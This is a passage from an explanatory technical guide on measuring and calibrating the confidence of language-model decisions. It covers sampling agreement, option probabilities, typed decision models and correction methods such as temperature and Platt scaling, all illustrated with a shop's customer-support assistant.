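GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and doesn't reason at length before answering. The students also wrote their own prompts, and some of the questions may have had wrong answer keys, so the exact error rates may not carry over to other settings. But a test of newer Claude models on 48 of the questions had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, at 0.94, but was right 58% of the time, compared with 63% for the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. Ding suggests that training on human ratings may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, though the study didn't test this explanation.

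### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared the two signals on the same questions, using three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. When they drew several answers, they averaged the stated confidence across the largest group of matching answers. They also tested a combined score, the mean of that average and the agreement share. The table gives the AUROC for each.

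| Signal | Answers drawn | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities, law and business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

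Agreement performed worse than stated confidence here, the opposite of what Zollo and colleagues found. The number of samples probably explains part of the difference. Two answers either match or don't, which leaves most questions tied, whereas 100 answers allow a much finer ranking. The models and questions also differed.

The combined score did best, and with two answers it beat either signal alone with eight. Suppose the assistant proposes a replacement twice, stating 0.85 and then 0.75. The agreement is 1 and the average stated confidence is 0.80, so the combined score is 0.90. If the second answer had been a refund and the assistant had kept the first answer, with its stated confidence of 0.85, the agreement would have been 0.5 and the combined score 0.675. The exact weighting hardly mattered, as long as both signals counted. These results are about ranking, and Del and colleagues didn't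 measure whether a combined score of 0.90 means 90% accuracy.

Averaging stated confidence over several answers doesn't necessarily improve its calibration. Wang and colleagues, who developed CalibSFT, tried this on Qwen3-8B, usually with four answers per question. Even after CalibSFT, the averaged score had an ECE of 0.097 on mathematics and 0.182 on the other tests, no better than a single answer. Averaging smooths out random variation between answers but doesn't correct overconfidence that they all share.

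### When the model repeats a mistake

Suppose the shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30 yesterday, but the assistant's prompt still contains the old policy. A customer reports a fault on day 45. The assistant wrongly proposes a replacement in all ten samples, so its sampled confidence is 1 and its semantic entropy is 0. Sampling varies the model's wording and reasoning, but every sample uses the same prompt and training. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limited their claims to errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

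Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. As the models in two families grew larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Sampling may therefore miss a larger share of a model's errors as the model improves. Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but consistent errors with AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54. This drop was almost guaranteed, since the researchers selected the consistent errors for their lack of disagreement. The drop for P(True), from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75, is more informative because P(True) doesn't depend on agreement.

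Asking a different model can expose some of these mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Ding found more overlap on multiple-choice questions. On the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, about twice as often as their general preferences among the options would predict. Disagreement between two models is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but their agreement is weaker evidence that it's right.

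Some agreement comes from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of them. If the assistant chooses from a list of actions, the wrapper can shuffle the list before each sample, so that a preference for the first or last item shows up as disagreement.

### The cost of extra calls

Developers often add a wrapper to save money, but sampling several answers per request can cancel the saving. Suppose a call to the support assistant costs 1 unit and a call to a stronger model costs 10. Sending all 1,000 requests to the stronger model costs 10,000 units. Calling the assistant once per request and escalating the 300 least confident answers costs 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000. If the assistant answers every request ten times and the wrapper still escalates 300, the total is 13,000, which is more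 than using the stronger model for everything. With two answers per request the total is 5,000, and with seven it is 10,000, the same as using only the stronger model.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) leaves agreement scores out of its study of cascades for this reason. Reasoning models make the problem worse, because the model has to reason from the start for each sample. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens (word pieces) per sample.

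When the fallback is an employee, ten calls to a cheap model may cost far less than a few minutes of that person's time, so sampling can save money even if it avoids only a few reviews.

A wrapper can also stop sampling once one answer has a clear majority. In a simulation on the students' data, Ding found that this cut the average number of answers from 50 to 19.8 without changing the error rate of the majority answer. The wrapper can also sample only where the result could change the decision. With a threshold of 0.85 on stated confidence, it could draw nine more answers for only the 150 requests at 0.75, adding 1,350 calls instead of 9,000.

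### Predicting agreement from one answer

Zollo and colleagues do the extra sampling in advance. The model answers each of several hundred past questions twice, and a program records whether the two answers match. The probability of a match equals the first answer's true share, so the match rate over many similar cases estimates their average share, though a single match is weak evidence about any one question. If the second answer matched the first in 82 of 100 past cases with similar scores, a new answer with a similar score gets a confidence of 0.82. Nobody has to label the answers, and the wrapper makes only one call per new request.

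The initial score can come from the probabilities of the model's words or from a small predictor trained on the matches. The trained version, using two answers per past question, had an average ECE of 0.083, about as good as drawing 100 answers for every new question. Its AUROC was only 0.685, against 0.836 for the full sampling, so it lost most of full sampling's advantage in ranking answers. It also has the same weakness as other agreement measures, since an error that the model always repeats counts as a match.

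Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train a model to state a confidence based on repeated sampling. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli registered the training plan and success criteria before collecting the evaluation data. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but the method needs an answer key because the target depends on how many answers are correct, rather than how many match.

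Under the registered plan, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the project should have stopped under the rules set in advance. The plan kept only the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. Nearly all of those questions had high confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of when to state low confidence.

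After seeing the failure, Cacioli changed the training set to all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, which suggests that the targets made the difference. But accuracy was still only 49.7%, and the experiment used one model and one training run. The model had also learned to state its confidence as either 5% or 95% almost every time. Its answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time and those at 95% were right 77.1%, so both confidence levels were off by more than 17 percentage points.

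## Reading probabilities and margins from the model's output

A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When the support assistant replies with a single letter from a list of actions, the wrapper can use that letter's probability as its confidence score. This takes one call, whereas estimating the same probability by repeated sampling takes ten. The wrapper needs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, or a hosted service that returns token probabilities.

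### From token probabilities to option probabilities

The prompt gives each option a code and includes an instruction to reply with the code alone. Suppose the options for the cracked tablet are A (replacement), B (refund) and C (request for a photograph). The model gives A a probability of 0.47, B 0.44 and C 0.07, with the remaining 0.02 spread over all other tokens. The wrapper drops the 0.02 and divides the other three probabilities by their total, 0.98, to get 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07.

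The dropped share is usually small. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) read probabilities from two open-weight models this way, and the valid codes held at least 93% of the probability in 99% of questions. But the share depends on the question. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked a model whether one of two labels applied, and "yes" and "no" together held less than 80% of the probability in about 30% of cases. A large dropped share means that the model would probably have written something else, perhaps a question to the customer. The wrapper should record the share, because it can't be recovered from the probabilities after they are divided by their total.

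The position of the token also matters. If the wrapper reads the first token of the reply, the model has not yet reasoned in writing. If the model reasons first, the probabilities mostly reflect the conclusion it reached. After "so the customer is due a refund", the next token will almost certainly be B, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### Why longer answers are harder to score

An option written out in words usually takes several tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs:

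P(option) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₘ | w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)

The probability a model assigns to an answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. No token probability exceeds 1, so longer answers tend to score lower. For example, twenty tokens at 0.95 each give an answer probability of only 0.36. The geometric mean of the token probabilities corrects for length, but it is not the probability of the answer.

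Different wordings of the same action also split its probability. Suppose the model gives "send a replacement" 0.30, "ship a new tablet" 0.25 and "refund the customer" 0.35. The refund is the most probable wording, but replacement is the more probable action, at 0.55. A sequence probability measures how likely the model is to write those exact words, so it is a poor guide to whether the action is right. Giving each action a single-token code avoids both problems when the list of actions is fixed.

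### Option names and order

Codes and names can also distort the probabilities. Deußer and colleagues first used numbers as codes in their test, but switched to letters after the code 36 happened to match the answer to "which element has atomic number 36".

An option's name, if meaningful, can override its description. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 early papers, describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two option descriptions. The correct description stayed the same, but the AUROC of Jev, a commercial model discussed below, fell from 0.815 to 0.581. If the shop names an option "approve" and describes it as "hold the refund for a manager", the model may respond to the name. A developer can test for this by replacing the names with neutral ones and checking whether the decisions change.

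Option order had little effect on average accuracy when Deußer and colleagues moved every answer to a different letter on 2,207 calculation-heavy exam questions. Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%, and the accuracy of the two open-weight models changed by half a percentage point or less. But individual answers can change even when the average stays the same, as they did when Ding shuffled the options for GPT-4.1 mini. Averaging the probabilities over two or more orders reduces the effect of option order, but requires a call for each order.

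### Four scores from the same probabilities

Once the wrapper has a probability for every option, it can summarise them in several ways. With K options in descending order of probability, p₁, p₂ and so on, the common scores are:

- top probability = p₁
- top-two margin = p₁ − p₂
- entropy-based score = 1 − H / ln K, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ
- rescaled score = (K × p₁ − 1) / (K − 1)

H is the entropy from the previous section, but calculated from option probabilities instead of shares of sampled answers. The entropy-based and rescaled scores both run from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability. The rescaled score equals the top probability minus the average of the others.

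Here are three invented requests to the shop, each with the same three options.

| Request | Replacement | Refund | Photograph | Top-two margin | Entropy-based score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked tablet | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Dead battery | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Flickering screen | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

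The cracked tablet ranks above the dead battery by top probability but far below it by margin. It ranks below the flickering screen by top probability but above it by the entropy-based score, because the model gives the photograph almost no probability for the tablet.

If the probabilities are calibrated, the system should compare the top probability with the threshold, as in Chow's rule. The other scores help show why a case is uncertain. For the tablet, one question to the customer might settle the choice between a replacement and a refund, while for the battery all three actions are still plausible.

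With two options, all four scores rank cases identically. With any fixed number of options, the top probability and the rescaled score rank cases identically, so a threshold on one converts exactly into a threshold on the other. The conversion depends on the number of options. A rescaled score of 0.70 corresponds to a top probability of 0.85 with two options but 0.73 with ten.

Products use the word "confidence" for different scores, which can mislead developers. Jev's confidence is the rescaled score, according to the documented formula reproduced in *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Laya, an open-weight model, returns the entropy-based score as "confidence" and the top probability as "answer_confidence". A shop that wants a top probability of at least 0.80 needs a Jev confidence threshold of 0.775 for a choice among nine actions, but 0.60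 for a question with two options.

### Typed decision models

A developer sends a typed decision model some information (such as a customer's message and order record), a question and a list of options with descriptions, and the model returns only a probability for each option. TypeSafe, an AI company, launched this class of product with Jev in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), called the training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions and promised calibrated probabilities with every answer. TypeSafe has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward.

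Jev answers three types of question. A choice question divides the probability among up to 255 options. A yes/no question returns the probability of yes. A score question returns a probability for each of 2 to 10 ordered levels, along with their weighted average. Brom and Weigang calculated that 1,000 short decisions cost 1.6 US cents, which would cover all of the shop's requests if they were of similar length.

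Laya's published code shows one way to build such a model. It puts a marker token before each option and reads the options and the customer's information together. It then converts the model's internal representation at each marker into a score, z, using the same function for every option. The probability of option j is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵢ)

where the sum covers all the options. Because the function is the same for every option, the developer can change the list from one request to the next without retraining.

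Within a week of Jev's launch, Willison (2026) described an open-weight recreation called Kev in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*. After about a month, Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026) counted at least twenty alternatives, including open models from Cloudflare and Perplexity. Smith (2026) reported in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that Microsoft built its version by further training the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B. OpenAI's version, built on GPT-6 Luna, became generally available on 22 October, according to the company's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026).

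The new interface doesn't seem to make decisions more accurate by itself. Tang and Zheng found few studies that compared it with ordinary token probabilities from a similar model, and those showed little or no advantage. In one, a dedicated decision output and ordinary letter probabilities both had an accuracy of 0.761. In another, token probabilities from a model trained to write its answers had an AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.972 for a matched typed model. The two had the same ECE after correction. A developer who already runs an open-weight model can therefore get similar information from its token probabilities, though Jev may still be faster or cheaper.

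Typed models also give no reasons, so an employee who receives an uncertain case sees the probabilities but not what made the case difficult. In *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers*, Rao (2026) advises developers to include everything relevant in the request, because the model can't ask for missing details.

### Calibration by type of question

Deußer and colleagues, at the University of Bonn, tested Jev on 37 public datasets covering subjects from film reviews to legal clauses. They wrote one question template per dataset, finalized it before the test and sent about 346,000 requests for less than $10. They put the same questions to two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read the answers from next-token probabilities with reasoning switched off. The table shows the ECE for each question type, with all datasets of that type pooled. For yes/no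 questions, the ECE compares the probability of yes with how often yes was correct.

| Type of question | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Single yes/no | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes/no questions, one per label | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

Jev's choice probabilities were well calibrated overall, but three large datasets supplied 63% of the answers. The average expected calibration error (ECE) over the 22 choice datasets was 0.061, and Jev was overconfident on 20 of them. Calibration was usually worst where accuracy was low. The highest ECE, 0.279, came from a dataset whose emotion labels were based on hashtags, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from wrong labels.

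On single yes/no questions, Jev's probabilities of yes were slightly too low. This had a large effect in a small test of 116 messages, some of which contained prompt injections (text meant to hijack a model's instructions). Jev ranked the attacks above the harmless messages almost perfectly (AUROC 0.982), but at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged only half of the attacks.

Jev's probabilities were instead too high when each request asked a separate yes/no question for every possible label, such as each of 28 emotions. Its average probability of yes was 0.209, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it can't use the fact that a comment usually expresses only one or two emotions. For the same reason, a shop that needs to pick one of nine actions should use a choice question instead of nine yes/no questions.

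Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets, lower on 9, and the same on one. Its calibration advantage was less consistent. Averaged over the 33 datasets with a choice or yes/no question, Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074 and Qwen's was 0.075. Gemma's was 0.184, so reading token probabilities doesn't guarantee good calibration.

Confidence was useful for choosing which answers to accept. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 possible topics, Jev's accuracy was 79.7% across all its answers and 96.3% on the more confident half. Qwen's more confident half was 94.5% accurate. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult reasoning questions, the more confident half was 86.9% accurate for Jev, 88.0% for Qwen and 63.2% for Gemma.

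These results may be better than a developer would get on private data, because some of the benchmarks may have been in Jev's training data. On MMLU, a long-established exam benchmark, Jev did better on the calculation-heavy subjects than on the rest, even though TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness. The opposite was true of both open-weight models. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev was trained on the questions, though they couldn't confirm it.

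Option probabilities always add up to 1, even when none of the options fits. If the shop's list contains only a replacement and a refund, a question about opening hours will still make one of them look more likely than the other. An explicit "none of these" option lets the model assign that probability to neither. On a routing dataset with 150 topics and such an option, Jev identified 77.6% of the requests that belonged to none of the topics. In a study by He and colleagues, Jev had an option for missing information when it checked patient records against medical criteria. On one dataset, it correctly chose this option for 56.3% of the conditions that the record left open, compared with 9.9% for Qwen Flash, a model that wrote its answers.

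### When the probability is 1.00

Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, so 1.00 means at least 0.995. Brom and Weigang tested Jev on 1,000 short virtual-assistant commands, in Portuguese and in English, with five possible meanings for each. In Portuguese, Jev gave one of the meanings a probability of 1.00 for 728 commands, and 724 of those answers were right (99.45%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.60% to 99.85%). In English, 776 of 780 were right. The results are consistent with unrounded probabilities of 0.995 or more, but not with a literal probability of 1, because some of the answers were wrong.

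The commands were fairly easy because the four wrong meanings were chosen at random. When Brom and Weigang instead took most of the wrong meanings from the same topic as the right one, Jev's overall accuracy in Portuguese fell by 4.2 percentage points.

Rounding also limits what the wrapper can do with the scores. Nearly three quarters of the Portuguese answers shared the value 1.00, so a shop that could tolerate only one error in 1,000 accepted requests could not meet that limit by raising the threshold. Corrections that stretch or compress the probabilities don't help either, because they leave every 1.00 unchanged. Near zero, steps of 0.01 are too coarse for rare events, such as a type of fraud that affects one order in 500.

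### Calibration on less familiar tasks

Tang and Zheng reviewed papers posted between 19 and 24 September 2026, within days of Jev's launch. Jev's calibration varied widely from task to task. When it labelled descriptions of road crashes, its probabilities implied that 4.8% of the labels applied, but human readers found that 2.7% did. In a study of whether it could detect misbehaviour by other AI systems, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168.

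High confidence was sometimes misplaced. In a test of choosing software tools, Jev's wrong choices had an average confidence of 0.778. On an empathy-labelling task, it was highly confident although its accuracy was close to that of always choosing the most common label. When it graded other models' answers against detailed criteria, its AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.70.

One of the papers compared Jev with 19 language models on the kind of text labelling that social scientists do. Jev was better calibrated than most of the models, judged by their stated confidence, but worse than the best three. After a temperature correction, which uses one fitted number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, some cheap language models were better calibrated than Jev. The correction needs labelled cases, but a developer who has them may get better probabilities from a model they already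 use.

These papers covered essentially one version of Jev over nine days, so their exact figures may not apply to later versions. Of the 27 that tested a model, 12 gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. The variation between tasks is better supported, because the larger Bonn study also found it.

### Whether linked answers obey the rules of probability

Even well-calibrated probabilities may contradict each other for a single case. If the probability that a customer is entitled to a refund is 0.7, the probability that the customer isn't should be 0.3. If the model returned 0.6 instead, the wrapper would take different actions depending on how the developer worded the question.

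Li and colleagues tested this on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. They asked whether each label applied, whether it did not, whether one of the other two did, and which of the three was right. For Jev, the sum of the probabilities of a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Random variation between identical requests would account for only about 0.013 of that.

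Qwen3.8-27B did worse, and its results depended on how the researchers obtained the probabilities. The average miss was 0.293 with first-token probabilities and 0.122 when Qwen stated its probabilities in writing. With the first-token method, Qwen gave both a statement and its negation a probability below 0.5 in 196 of 480 pairs. In the shop, that would mean answering no both to "is this customer entitled to a refund?" and to "is it true that this customer is not entitled to a refund?"

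Jev's errors were largest when it was unsure. Its average error was 0.142 for statements it rated between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 for statements it rated at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Jev also gave single labels too much probability. The probabilities from its three separate yes/no questions added up to 1.14 on average and exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items. The probability for a given label differed by 0.09 on average between the yes/no question and the choice question.

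Li and colleagues therefore advise against mixing question types in one decision rule. If the shop set its threshold of 0.80 using choice questions, it should not apply that threshold to yes/no answers, since a difference of 0.09 could easily move a request across it.

The test needs no labelled cases, so a developer can run it on recent requests by asking the model a yes/no question and its negation. If the two probabilities add up to much more or less than 1, at least one of them is wrong. A sum close to 1 is much weaker evidence that both are right, since a model that answered 0.5 to everything would also pass.

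## Turning a raw score into a probability

A confidence score that is consistently too high or too low can still be useful, because a developer can measure the error on past cases and correct for it. The correction is a small function that runs after the model call, turning the raw score into a probability. The model itself doesn't change. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect past requests, run the current model and prompt on them, and have employees mark each answer right or wrong.
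2. Set some of these cases aside for testing. The rest are the calibration set.
3. Fit the correction to the calibration set.
4. Apply the correction to the test cases and compare confidence with accuracy, both overall and for each important type of request.
5. If the match is good enough, add the correction to the wrapper and choose the threshold on the corrected scale.

### Four ways to correct a score

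Binning is the simplest method. It sorts the calibration cases into groups with similar scores and replaces every score in a group with the group's accuracy:

corrected confidence = right answers in the group / all answers in the group

The support assistant outputs only five scores, so each score can be its own group. Scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55 become probabilities of 0.92, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. These probabilities are less reliable when a group contains fewer cases. With 500 requests in the top group, the 95% confidence interval around 0.92 runs from 0.89 to 0.94, while with 50 in the bottom group, the interval around 0.40 runs from 0.28 to 0.54.

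Isotonic regression uses the data to choose the groups. It finds the non-decreasing function f that minimises Σ(f(cᵢ) − zᵢ)², where cᵢ is the raw score and zᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It starts with a group for each distinct score and merges neighbouring groups when the one with the higher score has the lower accuracy. Suppose a small calibration set has 7 right answers out of 10 at 0.65 but only 9 out of 15 at 0.75. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both scores 16/25, or 0.64. On the full 1,000 requests, accuracy already rises with confidence, so it gives the same result as binning.

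Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Here logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the result back to a probability. The parameter a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all up or down.

Temperature scaling has one parameter, T, and adjusts the probabilities of all the options together:

qⱼ = pⱼ^(1/T) / Σ pᵢ^(1/T)

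In temperature scaling, a temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The calculation is the same as for the temperature setting in sampling, but here the developer fits T to labelled cases, usually by choosing the value with the lowest log loss. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability given to the right option. For a single confidence score, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0.

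*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician David Cox's 1958 test of whether probabilities vary too much or too little. The idea became standard for neural networks after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that this single parameter often worked better than more flexible corrections on image and document classifiers.

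The table shows three of the corrections fitted to the assistant's 1,000 requests. The fitted parameters are a = 0.97 and b = −0.36 for Platt scaling and T = 1.24 for temperature scaling.

| Stated confidence | Requests | Binning | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
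| 0.65 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Temperature scaling works well for high confidence scores but badly for low ones. It can move a single confidence score towards 0.5 but never past it, so it can't turn 0.55 into 0.40. Platt scaling can, because its intercept, b, shifts the whole curve.

### How many labels each method needs

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, compared the four methods on 1,065 questions answered by Laya, the open-weight typed decision model. They divided the questions into four groups by type and number of options, and fitted a separate correction to each. The ECE figures below are averages over the four groups. Without correction, the average ECE was 0.143.

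| Method | Labels needed per group | ECE on the fitting data | ECE on cases left out of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 20 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Binning | 40 | 0.000 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 | 0.000 | 0.074 |

The second column shows how many labels it took to bring the error below 65% of its original value. Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at about 40 labels per group. A language model wrote and labelled all the questions, so the numbers are a rough guide at best.

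Isotonic regression needs the most labels because it can fit almost any rising curve, including one produced by chance. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, committed in advance to the method with the lowest log loss on a calibration set of 1,000 decisions. That was isotonic regression, at 0.446, against 0.520 for a single temperature. On new decisions, its log loss was 0.774, worse than the 0.703 of the uncorrected scores, while the single temperature's was 0.536. Isotonic regression had given some correct options a probability near zero, which log loss penalises heavily. It still improved ECE from 0.204 to 0.051, so anyone checking only ECE would have missed the problem.

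The flexible methods did better on other data. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most on mathematics questions, because it could correct calibration curves that a single temperature could not. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression gave similar results, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

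A developer with a few dozen labels and a probability for every option should therefore start with temperature scaling. Platt scaling is a better first choice for stated confidence, where the wrapper has only one number per answer. Binning suits a score with few distinct values, like the assistant's, and isotonic regression is worth trying with several hundred labels or more. (UCCI, a router that chooses between cheap and expensive models, uses isotonic regression to correct its scores.)

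Temperature scaling can fail on small calibration sets. Mattei and Loureiro show that there is a single best T if the set contains at least one error. If it contains none, the fit pushes every confidence towards 1, which makes an overconfident model worse. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this, but also rules out the right correction for an underconfident model.

### Why correction doesn't improve the ranking

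AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. A correction that preserves this ranking doesn't change AUROC, so the assistant's is still 0.74 after binning. The trade-off between coverage and selective risk doesn't change either. Accepting requests with a corrected score of at least 0.80 gives the same 700 requests, with the same 80 errors, as accepting those with a raw score of at least 0.85.

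*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to 22 combinations of model and task. The slope a was positive every time, so the scaling never changed the order of the answers. Binning and isotonic regression can lose some of the ranking by giving different scores the same value.

With three or more options, temperature scaling can change how requests rank by top probability, although it never changes which option comes first within a request. Take the earlier probabilities for the cracked tablet (0.50, 0.49 and 0.01) and the dead battery (0.48, 0.26 and 0.26). With T = 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the battery request now ranks above the tablet request. The effect is usually small; in Nandakishore's study, AUROC rose from 0.766 to 0.780.

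### Results for Laya

Brom and Weigang fitted one temperature for each of several Laya versions using 1,000 virtual-assistant commands, then tested the temperatures on 1,000 others. The last column gives the highest ECE after the correction among request types with at least 30 test cases.

| Laya version | Language of commands | T | ECE before | ECE after | Worst type, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
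| Typed-decisions | English | 0.40 | 0.232 | 0.022 | 0.180 |
| English | English | 0.75 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 0.174 |
| Multilingual | English | 1.64 | 0.073 | 0.048 | 0.292 |
| Typed-decisions | Portuguese | 0.55 | 0.158 | 0.041 | 0.226 |
| English | Portuguese | 1.10 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.236 |
| Multilingual | Portuguese | 1.77 | 0.110 | 0.045 | 0.312 |

The typed-decisions version improved the most. It was badly underconfident, and a T of 0.40 made its probabilities more extreme. Nandakishore found the same underconfidence in this version on business decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice. A T of 0.469 cut ECE on those decisions from 0.204 to 0.037. The released model's built-in temperature settings for these questions were between 1.25 and 1.98, which made the underconfidence worse. Developers should therefore test a model's built-in correction on their own cases before relying on it.

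### Calibration by group

A single temperature corrects confidence only on average, so large errors can remain in particular groups. After correction, the multilingual version had an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese commands overall but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Some of that gap arises because ECE is biased upward in small groups, an effect Khan and Misri estimated by simulation. In a group of 25 questions, even perfectly calibrated scores had an ECE above 0.195 in one simulation out of 20.

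Overconfidence on some questions can also offset underconfidence on others, making the overall calibration error look small. In Khan and Misri's test, Laya was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five options, yet the ECE for all questions was only 0.073. Applying a single temperature raised it to 0.173 because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.039.

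Correcting each group separately can also improve the overall ranking, since it changes how the groups compare with each other. In the earlier example, the assistant's 500 requests at 0.95 were 400 password resets and 100 refund disputes. Binning the two types separately corrects the resets to 0.97 and the disputes to 0.72. The disputes now rank below the requests corrected to 0.80, and AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.78. A threshold of 0.80 accepts 600 requests with 52 errors, instead of 700 with 80. The improvement comes from using the request type, which the raw score did not reflect.

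Each group needs its own labels, so the groups can't be too narrow. But a group that is too broad can combine opposite errors. Among Laya's questions with three to five options, confidence ranged from 22 points below accuracy in Japanese to 15 points above it in Arabic. A developer might start with the few types of request where mistakes do the most harm.

### Scores that have already lost information

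Temperature scaling can't adjust Jev's rounded scores of 1.00, because 0 and 1 raised to any positive power stay the same. Binning could replace the 1.00 with the measured accuracy of the answers that received it, but those answers would all still share one value.

Rounding in a developer's own logs causes a similar problem. Khan and Misri worked from Laya probabilities stored to four decimal places, and nearly all the 12-option questions had at least one option at exactly zero. They had to replace the zeros with a small number before fitting, and the fitted temperature for the 12-option questions ranged from 2.25 to 4.20 depending on that number. Logging the model's unrounded scores avoids this.

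### Removing label and position bias first

Some errors come from how software reads the model's probabilities. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Nokia software that turns an ordinary open-weight model into a typed decision model by reading the probabilities of the option letters. The models favoured some letters and list positions regardless of the question. On a set of bank customers' questions with 20 possible topics, reversing the list of topics changed the answer 33% of the time, averaged over 11 models.

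To remove position bias, AnyJev asks the question once for each rotation of the list, so each option appears once in every position. It then averages the logarithms of each option's probabilities and converts the averages back to probabilities that add up to 1. This cancels the bias exactly if each position always adds the same amount to an option's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. In practice, rotation raised accuracy from 66.5% to 73.7%, but reversing the list still changed 14% of the answers.

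To remove label bias, AnyJev takes the average probability the model gave each option on other requests, raises it to the power 0.75, and divides the option's current probability by the result. Suppose the shop's model averages 0.50 for a replacement, 0.30 for a refund and 0.20 for a photograph. If it gives a new request 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, the correction changes these to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.11, which puts the refund first. The correction needs no labelled examples, but it lowers the probability of a replacement even if half the customers really do need one. It raised accuracy slightly on the bank questions, but on a larger test of 46,320 decisions it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 68.0% to 65.0%.

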